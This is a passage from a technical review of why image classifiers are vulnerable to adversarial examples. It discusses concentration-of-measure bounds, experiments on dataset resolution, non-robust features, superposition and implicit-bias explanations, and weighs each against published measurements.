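Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this geometry to classification errors in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The task is to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change the true class. From a point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

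Their theorem explains why errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a bell curve. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Errors are furthest from other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but in 500 dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all had errors about as far away as their error rates allowed.

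The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it does not make adversarial examples unavoidable. A perfect classifier exists for the two spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues obtained one by training a simpler network that squares weighted sums of its inputs. When they trained the same network on only a million points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but an attack could still find errors. Errors also appeared when training started from a perfect classifier, because the usual loss measures average performance and can keep falling while the worst case gets worse.

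### A bound that applies even to perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that does not depend on errors. They consider images as points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and suppose that each class has a probability density, whose highest value is U. For data spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the more tightly a class is packed, the larger U becomes. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random input from this class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an input with a different predicted label, with probability at least

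$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent in the published theorem contains 2π, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* treats as a misprint and corrects to π.

Inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure, nearly all of the cube lies within ε of them. The safe volume that remains is at most the fraction in the formula. If a class has peak density U, the probability that an input from that class falls in the safe volume is at most U times that volume.

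For uniform data and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 0.018, which is less than 5/255. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of dimensions grows, although typical distances between points do grow, and two random points in this cube are about 23 apart.

This definition of an adversarial example counts any change of label, including a correct one. A perfect classifier changes its label only when the true class changes, so every adversarial example the theorem guarantees for it is an input that has moved into another class. In that case, the theorem shows that the classes are too close together for the budget, and no defence could or should prevent the change of label.

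The bound is also very sensitive to U. It falls to zero once U reaches about 145 at ε = 1, or about 7 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5. Suppose a class were spread evenly over a box in which each of the 3,072 values could take 90% of its full range. Such a class would still consist mostly of coloured noise, but the box would fill only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U would exceed 10¹⁴⁰. The bound would then stay at zero until ε reached about 10, which is 20 times the usual budget.

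The same formula gives an even weaker guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 8/255, the guarantee is below zero even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that this is not a flaw in the proof, because some sets in the cube do expand this slowly in the ℓ∞ norm. One such set comes from the example by Ding and colleagues in which the first coordinate alone decides the class. The guarantee is stronger for attacks that change a limited number of pixels. On uniform data with 784 values, as in MNIST, changing 65 of them is enough for 99% of inputs.

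### Enlarging MNIST without adding information

Shafahi and colleagues asked whether more pixels make a dataset harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 gives 56 × 56 images and b = 4 gives 112 × 112.

They prove that enlarging the digits does not worsen the best possible robustness. If every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes of length ε on some share of images, every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on the same share, and the reverse also holds. Copying each pixel into b² places multiplies all distances between images by b, and a classifier can undo the enlargement by averaging each block. The enlarged images have more pixels but vary in no more dimensions than the originals, and U grows exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger budget.

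The trained networks matched this prediction only after adversarial training. The size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them then doubled each time the image width doubled. With ordinary training, networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. The theorem rules out the data as the cause, so ordinary training must have produced this weakness.

The 56 × 56 digits have 3,136 values, almost as many as CIFAR-10 images, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, which vary in more ways and so should have a smaller U. The comparison shows that the number of values cannot explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanation based on U is more speculative, because nobody can measure the peak density of a class of photographs,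 and gradient-based ℓ2 attacks sometimes overestimate the robustness of MNIST networks.

### Measuring concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers have tried to measure how concentrated image datasets are without assuming a formula for the distribution. In a simple version of this on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A classifier with about the same error rate could therefore keep its errors about five times as far away. Such a region exists because MNIST images, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others.

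Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. Suppose a classifier must misclassify at least a small share α of unmodified images. The method searches for a region that contains this share and has as few images as possible within the attacker's reach. The share of images within reach, including those inside the region, estimates the lowest robust error that the geometry allows. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the permitted regions grow together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robustly trained networks of the time had much higher robust errors than these estimated limits in most settings.

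On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best region found in earlier work gave a robust error of 18.1%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans lowered this to 6.3% in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), using regions with a single flat boundary. So concentration alone allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44%, and the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches about 75%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these benchmarks.

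Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a network could learn the classifier behind the 93.7%. Building it requires already knowing the correct labels, because it gives the correct label everywhere except in the chosen region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the measurement ignores the labels, so the errors can be placed wherever the geometry is most convenient, and the result misstates the limit for realistic classifiers. The true limit could therefore be well below 93.7%, but then concentration would not be the reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly calls the sphere theorem a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

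### When robust classifiers can exist

In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal described the condition that the data must meet for a robust classifier to be possible. They call a class localized if nearly all of its probability lies in a set S whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-an},$$

where C and a are positive constants. The box in the earlier example, with 90% of the range in each dimension, meets this condition with a = 0.105. Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier resists attacks of a given size on enough of the data, at least one class must be localized, at a rate a that depends on the size of the attack. Localization is necessary but not sufficient, since two localized classes could lie side by side. A robust classifier is guaranteed to exist if the localized classes are also far enough apart.

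*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, published in June 2026, measured localization on three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, which a classifier must tell apart. The researchers shrank the images to several resolutions, so that each dataset shows the same subjects with different numbers of pixels. For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary, drew the smallest box along those directions that contains all the images, and computed

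$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}.$$

A larger λ means a more localized class. The number e^(−λ) is the typical width of the box in one direction.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

These are averages over the classes. On VegSeed, the typical width falls from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. Uniform data would fill the cube at every resolution, so the classes become less uniform as the number of pixels grows. Even with the smallest λ in the table, 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous for realistic attacks. It rises above zero only when the mean squared change per value exceeds about 0.25. The mean squared difference per value between two random points in the cube is 0.17, and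 the attacks in the study needed less than 0.001.

The growth of λ is less certain than its size. Measuring a box in n dimensions takes more than n images, so the researchers created at least 30,000 versions of the images in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. There are about ten images per dimension at 32 × 32 but just over one at 96 × 96, and a box drawn around so few images will be too thin in many directions. Part of the growth in λ probably comes from this shortage. The researchers describe the extra images as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class.

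### The same pictures at four resolutions

Real classes violate the assumptions of the impossibility theorems, so the theorems cannot predict whether larger images are easier to attack. The June 2026 study tested this at 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. It used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a classifier on top of the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It tested each design with no defence and with each of three defences: JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training. In total there were 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

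The researchers used a form of PGD that stops at the first change that fools the network, and tuned its settings to keep that change small. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution. The last two columns convert it to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

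| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Length at 64 × 64 | Length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

From the lowest resolution to the highest, the mean squared change fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 22-fold on ResynthDB. The trend also held at other success rates and, with a few exceptions, for individual designs and defences. For an undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30, for example, the change fell from 13.5 to 1.7 millionths. Attacks therefore became easier as the classes became more localized, the opposite of what localization alone would suggest.

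"Easier" here refers to the change per pixel value. The total length of the change grew on all three datasets, though far more slowly than the number of values in an image, which is 39 times as large at 400 × 400 as at 64 × 64. If the data behaved like enlarged MNIST digits, the change per value would stay the same and the total length would grow about 6-fold. If a change of fixed length were enough at every resolution, as the theorem for uniform data suggests, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. The measured figures lie between these two cases.

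The experiment keeps the subject of each picture constant but changes how much information the picture contains. Shrinking a photograph removes fine texture, which a network trained on the larger version can learn to rely on. This matters most for ResynthDB, where the traces that distinguish one image generator from another may be very faint. The mean squared change for an undefended ResNet-50 there fell more than 130-fold, so even the total length of the change became smaller. The researchers also suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification relies on weaker cues.

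Two details of the training could exaggerate the trend. The designs other than CLIP started from ImageNet weights, which may suit some resolutions better than others. The adversarial training also used the same step size and number of steps at every resolution. If each step had a fixed Euclidean length, as is usual in ℓ2 attacks, the training attacks could move an image a distance of at most 2, which is a smaller change per pixel value in a larger image. Weaker training attacks would not explain the same trend in undefended networks.

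The study also covered targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. The researchers prove that for data with a bounded density, the extra distortion these attacks require becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows, provided that each label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube. In the experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust networks needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones on VegSeed at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it dropped to 2.3 at 128 × 128 and then rose to 3.9. The falling ratios on the first two datasets support the prediction, but they don't show that the proof applies to these images, because the study's measurements contradict the proof's assumption of a bounded density.

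The researchers do not determine what causes the resolution effect. It could come from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real image distributions, or the way neural networks are built.

### Networks with random weights

The third possibility has some theoretical support. A series of theorems shows that networks with random weights are easy to fool on any input, so the distribution of the data does not matter. The simplest case is a random weighted sum of N input values, where the sign of the sum decides the class. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum is much smaller than it would be if every weight had the same sign as its input. Moving the input x along the weight vector, in the direction that pushes the sum toward the opposite sign, changes the class after a distance of about ‖x‖/√N, which is the typical size of a single input value. For 3,072 values of about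 0.5, that distance is 0.5, and each value changes by roughly 2/255.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends such results from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, including networks with ReLU. The proof applies concentration of measure to the set of all rotations instead of to the data. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the weights of the first layer, and for random weights every rotation is equally likely. In a network whose activation functions are symmetric around zero, positive and negative scores are equally common among the rotated versions of an input. Almost every version then lies close to one whose score has the opposite sign. This proves that adversarial examples exist but does not give a way to find them.

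In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's score, however large the input is. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, this length matches the ‖x‖/√N of the simple case, which is essentially the smallest possible. In their proof, the score has magnitude at most a constant a, and its gradient has length at least another constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. A step of length 2a/C against a positive score therefore lowers it by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The same argument applies to a negative score with the step reversed.

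If the length of a perturbation stayed constant, its mean squared change would fall in inverse proportion to the number of pixels. That would be a 39-fold drop, which the June 2026 study approached on ResynthDB. This agreement is suggestive, but the theorems do not apply to the networks in that study, because the proofs need random weights and training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. A random network also has no useful accuracy, so changing its answer is not the same as making a good classifier fail. Daniely mentions separate work that proves adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks, but image classifiers are much deeper.

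The assumptions exclude many practical designs even before training. Both papers assume a fixed number of layers, except in Daniely's result for symmetric activation functions, which holds at any depth. Daniely and Mehalel also exclude ReLU, limit how much the number of channels can grow from layer to layer, and require the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions in the image. Daniely's theorem for ReLU networks has a similar requirement. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so neither result as stated covers an ordinary image classifier. The success of adversarial training is further evidence that training can remove much of the weakness a network may start with.

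### The inputs that a network labels with confidence

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also attribute the problem to the network, but they study trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it assigns that class with a probability above 90%, including inputs that are meaningless to a person. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the class's probability exceeds 90%.

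They measure the effective dimension of the samples in two ways. The main one is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and D if the variation is the same in every direction. The other method estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, which gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

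| Network and images | Input values | Participation ratio of confident inputs | Participation ratio of real images in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | About 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, scenes from the LSUN dataset | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |

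CLIP gave about the same result for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues argue that a confident region with so many dimensions fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it, whatever the image shows. Their simple model replaces the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d is 3,072. This argument depends on the shape of a network's confident region, which training can change. The earlier theorems concern the number of pixels or the distribution of the data.

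They tested the argument on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and random points lay further from their confident regions. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For a few classes in the more robust CIFAR-10 networks, the samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer. These classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140 in a network with 71% robust accuracy and about 300 in one with 60%. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

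The correlation may come partly from the sampling method. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio starts near the maximum. A network that is easy to fool becomes confident after a small change to the noise, so its samples are still mostly noise and keep a high ratio, whatever the overall shape of its confident region. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The 90% threshold adds to this effect, because robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly. The participation ratio could therefore be another measure of how easily small changes sway a network, rather than the cause of that sensitivity. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images and found only slightly smaller distances to the confident region, but they don't report the dimension for these searches.

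## Explanations built on synthetic data and tested on trained image networks

Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause of adversarial examples in what trained networks have learned. This is hard to study on photographs, because nobody knows all the patterns that distinguish a cat from a dog. Researchers have therefore developed several explanations of adversarial examples on synthetic data, where they decide which patterns predict the label, and then looked for the same effect in image networks.

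### Predictive features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive under attack:

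$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0,$$

where Δ is the set of permitted changes. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not, so a network learns both kinds.

The synthetic setting builds on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the best classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates are independent, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with a tiny mean therefore gets a large weight if its variance is much smaller than its mean.

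Suppose the first coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01. The weights are 1 and 1,000. The classifier is almost never wrong, but a change of length 0.1 takes a typical input across the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against a small ℓ2 attack leaves the mean as it was and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

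where λ falls as the budget grows. The robust classifier treats the precise coordinate as if it were noisy. With 1/λ = 0.25, the weights in the example become about 0.69 and 0.39, the distance to the boundary rises to about 0.92, and accuracy falls to about 85%. They also prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attack raises the loss least when the variance is the same in every direction. The distances that matter to the classifier then match the distances that limit the attacker.

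To look for non-robust features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to a person. For each training image, they chose a different target class, used PGD to find a small ℓ2 change that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and labelled the changed image with it. A photograph that still plainly shows a dog might carry the label "cat". In one version they chose the target at random, and in the other they used the next class in a fixed order. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

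| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, a network that learned only the visible content of the images would label dogs as the next class on the list and get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the faint changes. When the researchers built the set with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy on the true labels was only 5.8%, and 65.5% of the answers matched the shifted labels. The 43.7% result also counts against explanations in which adversarial examples are accidents of a limited training set, since a new network could learn nothing about real cats from such accidents.

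The higher accuracies on Restricted ImageNet do not show that larger photographs contain more useful non-robust features. Of the 203 ImageNet categories behind the dataset's nine classes, 118 are dog breeds. If the test images have the same proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. The 87.9% accuracy is still impressive, because the training labels were spread evenly over the classes and so would not bias the network towards dogs, but it mostly measures how well the network separates dogs from everything else.

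The experiment shows that non-robust features exist and that a network can learn from them. It does not show how many adversarial examples rely on them, and Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes. It also does not test the Gaussian model, because nobody varied the covariance of a photograph's features to see whether robustness changed. The Gaussian model does reproduce an earlier observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

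### Features that only a classifier finds useful

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet that contained mainly the features of either an ordinary network or a robust one. They used a method devised by Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an unrelated image and changes it until the chosen network's last internal layer responds as it does to the target image.

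They then trained networks on these sets using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They measured what each network had learned with a linear classifier on top of it. The scores are fractions of the accuracy that the same method reaches with original images.

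On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.79 of the original accuracy under all four methods, while non-robust features kept as little as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 0.65 under classification but only 0.14 under diffusion and 0.07 under contrastive learning. Attacks also transferred poorly between methods. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

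Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning. Their results limit how widely these features are useful, but don't contradict the relabelling experiment, which concerned only classification. The test is also hard for methods that learn without labels, because each image in the non-robust set still looks like the unrelated picture it started from. A method trained to reconstruct missing patches will mostly learn that visible picture, since a faint pattern that matters only for the label does little to help reconstruction. Low scores may therefore mean that the method didn't learn the pattern, not that the pattern carries no information.

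Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on the robust set gives a fairly robust classifier, with 48% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 22% to 29% at 0.5. Adversarial training gave 82% and 71% at the same budgets. Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on similar classifiers and found 19% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Without random flips and crops, the 19% fell to 8%. Selecting the right features makes a network more robust than ordinary training on the original data does, but it provides only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training does.

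### Attacks that rely on these features and attacks that do not

If non-robust features explain only some adversarial examples, researchers need a way to identify which ones. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) check whether an attack on one network also affects four others with the same design and training recipe but different random starting weights. An attack that changes a real feature of the data should affect all of them. They call a change that affects only the attacked network an adversarial bug. They measure the effect on the other four as the distance between those networks' average class probabilities before and after the attack, divided by the typical distance between unmodified images of the two classes.

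Crawford and colleagues used a method devised by Preetum Nakkiran to make attacks that fool one network but not others. After they applied the random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of these attacked images were classified correctly again, compared with about 5% for ordinary PGD. They also repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. With the non-transferring attacks, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly chance level.

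The table shows the share of successful attacks that had little effect on the other networks (a measured distance below 0.10). Crawford and colleagues used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on SVHN, so differences between the results on the two datasets may partly come from the networks.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, adversarial training |
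|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | | | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | | 34.7% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% | | 1.3% |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, bugs dominate at the smallest budget and almost vanish at the customary 8/255. The network may still have bugs at 8/255, because PGD keeps going after it first succeeds, and a larger budget lets it push an image further towards the target class until the change also affects other networks. The method examines the attack's final change, which is not always the smallest one that would have worked.

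The same effect complicates Crawford and colleagues' claim that adversarial training protects against bugs. By a rough calculation from their figures, bugs account for successful attacks on about 14% of all test images at 5/255 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 4% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the shares are under 1% for the ordinary network and about 10% for the adversarially trained one.

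Changing the training method gives better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but left the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the data features at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

Crawford and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why robust datasets are weak. Their network trained on such a set kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 also affected the other networks, so the shortfall came from non-robust features rather than bugs. They suggest that a robust feature can be built from many fragile ones, and that a new network may learn the fragile parts. If so, a dataset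 cannot determine which features the next network will use.

All of this assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features of the data. The networks also share an architecture, an optimiser and a training recipe, and a weakness that comes from any of these would transfer between them just as well. The paper says the assumption about shared features may fail on datasets where accuracy varies a lot between training runs.

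### Superposition

A different explanation puts the weakness in how a network stores features, whether or not the features themselves are fragile. A network layer with n units can represent more than n features if few of them are active at once. Each feature is then a direction in the layer's activations, and the directions overlap. This is superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many other features slightly. If feature i overlaps the target feature by cᵢ and the attacker raises it by δᵢ, the target changes by

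$$\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i.$$

If each feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising one feature by 0.05 shifts the target by 0.005, and raising 80 features by 0.05 each shifts it by 0.4.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this explanation in a toy model trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Because the true features are known, they could measure superposition from the weights. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present in the data, and trained 30 models on different settings. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were easier to attack. The one exception was a drop in vulnerability when the model stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

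They then tested whether adversarial training affects superposition. It reduced the number of features per hidden unit at a given sparsity, and features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary model as in a robust one. The robust models resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the pattern of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

In the toy model, each of the two properties affects the other. But the model does not classify its inputs, so "vulnerable" here means that a small change to the input causes a large reconstruction error. Changing how often features occur also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect they found.

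For images, they used published ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Because the true features of such networks are unknown, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, and took a low reconstruction error as a sign of little superposition. The error was lower for the more robust networks. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features, from about 126 to 351 in the last stage, where single-step FGSM attacks hardly raised it.

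Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they did not change superposition directly in an image network and know of no method for doing so. They changed robustness instead, and could think of no reason other than reduced superposition for the lower reconstruction error. The work of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features suggests another reason. A network trained to ignore fragile patterns would have fewer patterns to represent, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct. It would also have less superposition, but as a result of its robustness rather than the cause. It is also unclear which network's activations the autoencoders reconstruct, because the paper gives widths of 256 to 2,048 for the four stages of ResNet-18, and those are the widths of the larger ResNet-50.

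### What gradient descent chooses when a robust network exists

The third explanation concerns the training algorithm. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study data made of k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one label and a centre at distance √d from the origin. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so the classes are far apart and a robust classifier exists. They train a two-layer ReLU network, which may have far more weights than there are training examples.

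They rely on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights θ move in a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i,$$

where Φ is the network's score. In other words, training favours small weights that still classify every example with a margin. Frei and colleagues prove that any network of this kind does well on new examples, but that an ℓ2 change much smaller than √d flips its answer. Another two-layer network fits the same data and needs a change of the order of √d. The harmful change depends only on the data distribution, so a single one works on different inputs and different trained networks.

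A simplified classifier shows why this could happen. Suppose it adds up the directions of all k clusters, each with the sign of its label. At the centre of one cluster, only that cluster's direction contributes to the score, but an attacker can move against all k directions at once, so the distance to the boundary is √(d/k). With d = 3,072 dimensions and k = 9 clusters, this distance is about 18, compared with about 39 for a classifier that picks the nearest centre. The gap widens as clusters are added.

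Nothing in this proof involves images, and the assumptions are far from them. The theorem limits the number of clusters by

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle \mu^{(i)},\mu^{(j)}\rangle| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1}{10},$$

where μ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a centre and σ is the spread of the noise in each coordinate. At σ = 1, when the noise is about as long as the centres, not even two clusters satisfy this at the size of a CIFAR-10 image or a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. With exactly perpendicular centres and noise reduced to 1/√d, CIFAR-10's 3,072 values allow nine clusters. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the effect may well occur outside these limits, but that needs separate evidence.

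*Feature Averaging* (2024) finds that gradient descent tends to combine separate features in two-layer ReLU networks. It proposes giving the network more detailed labels so that it learns the features separately, and reports that this improved robustness on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because this remedy follows from the theory, the result is more informative than simply finding that image networks are fragile. But detailed labels also give the network more information about each image, so the improvement does not prove that feature averaging caused the original weakness.

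The measurements on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Frei and colleagues predict changes that fool every network trained on the same distribution, but Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 1/255 hardly affected other networks with the same design and training recipe.

### Synthetic images with a known answer

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built datasets of realistic-looking synthetic images drawn from known distributions, which let them compute the best possible classifier. They also worked out conditions under which that classifier resists attack. Convolutional networks trained on these images were vulnerable even when the best classifier was robust. Support vector machines with a radial kernel, which compare an input with stored training examples, were robust when trained on the same images.

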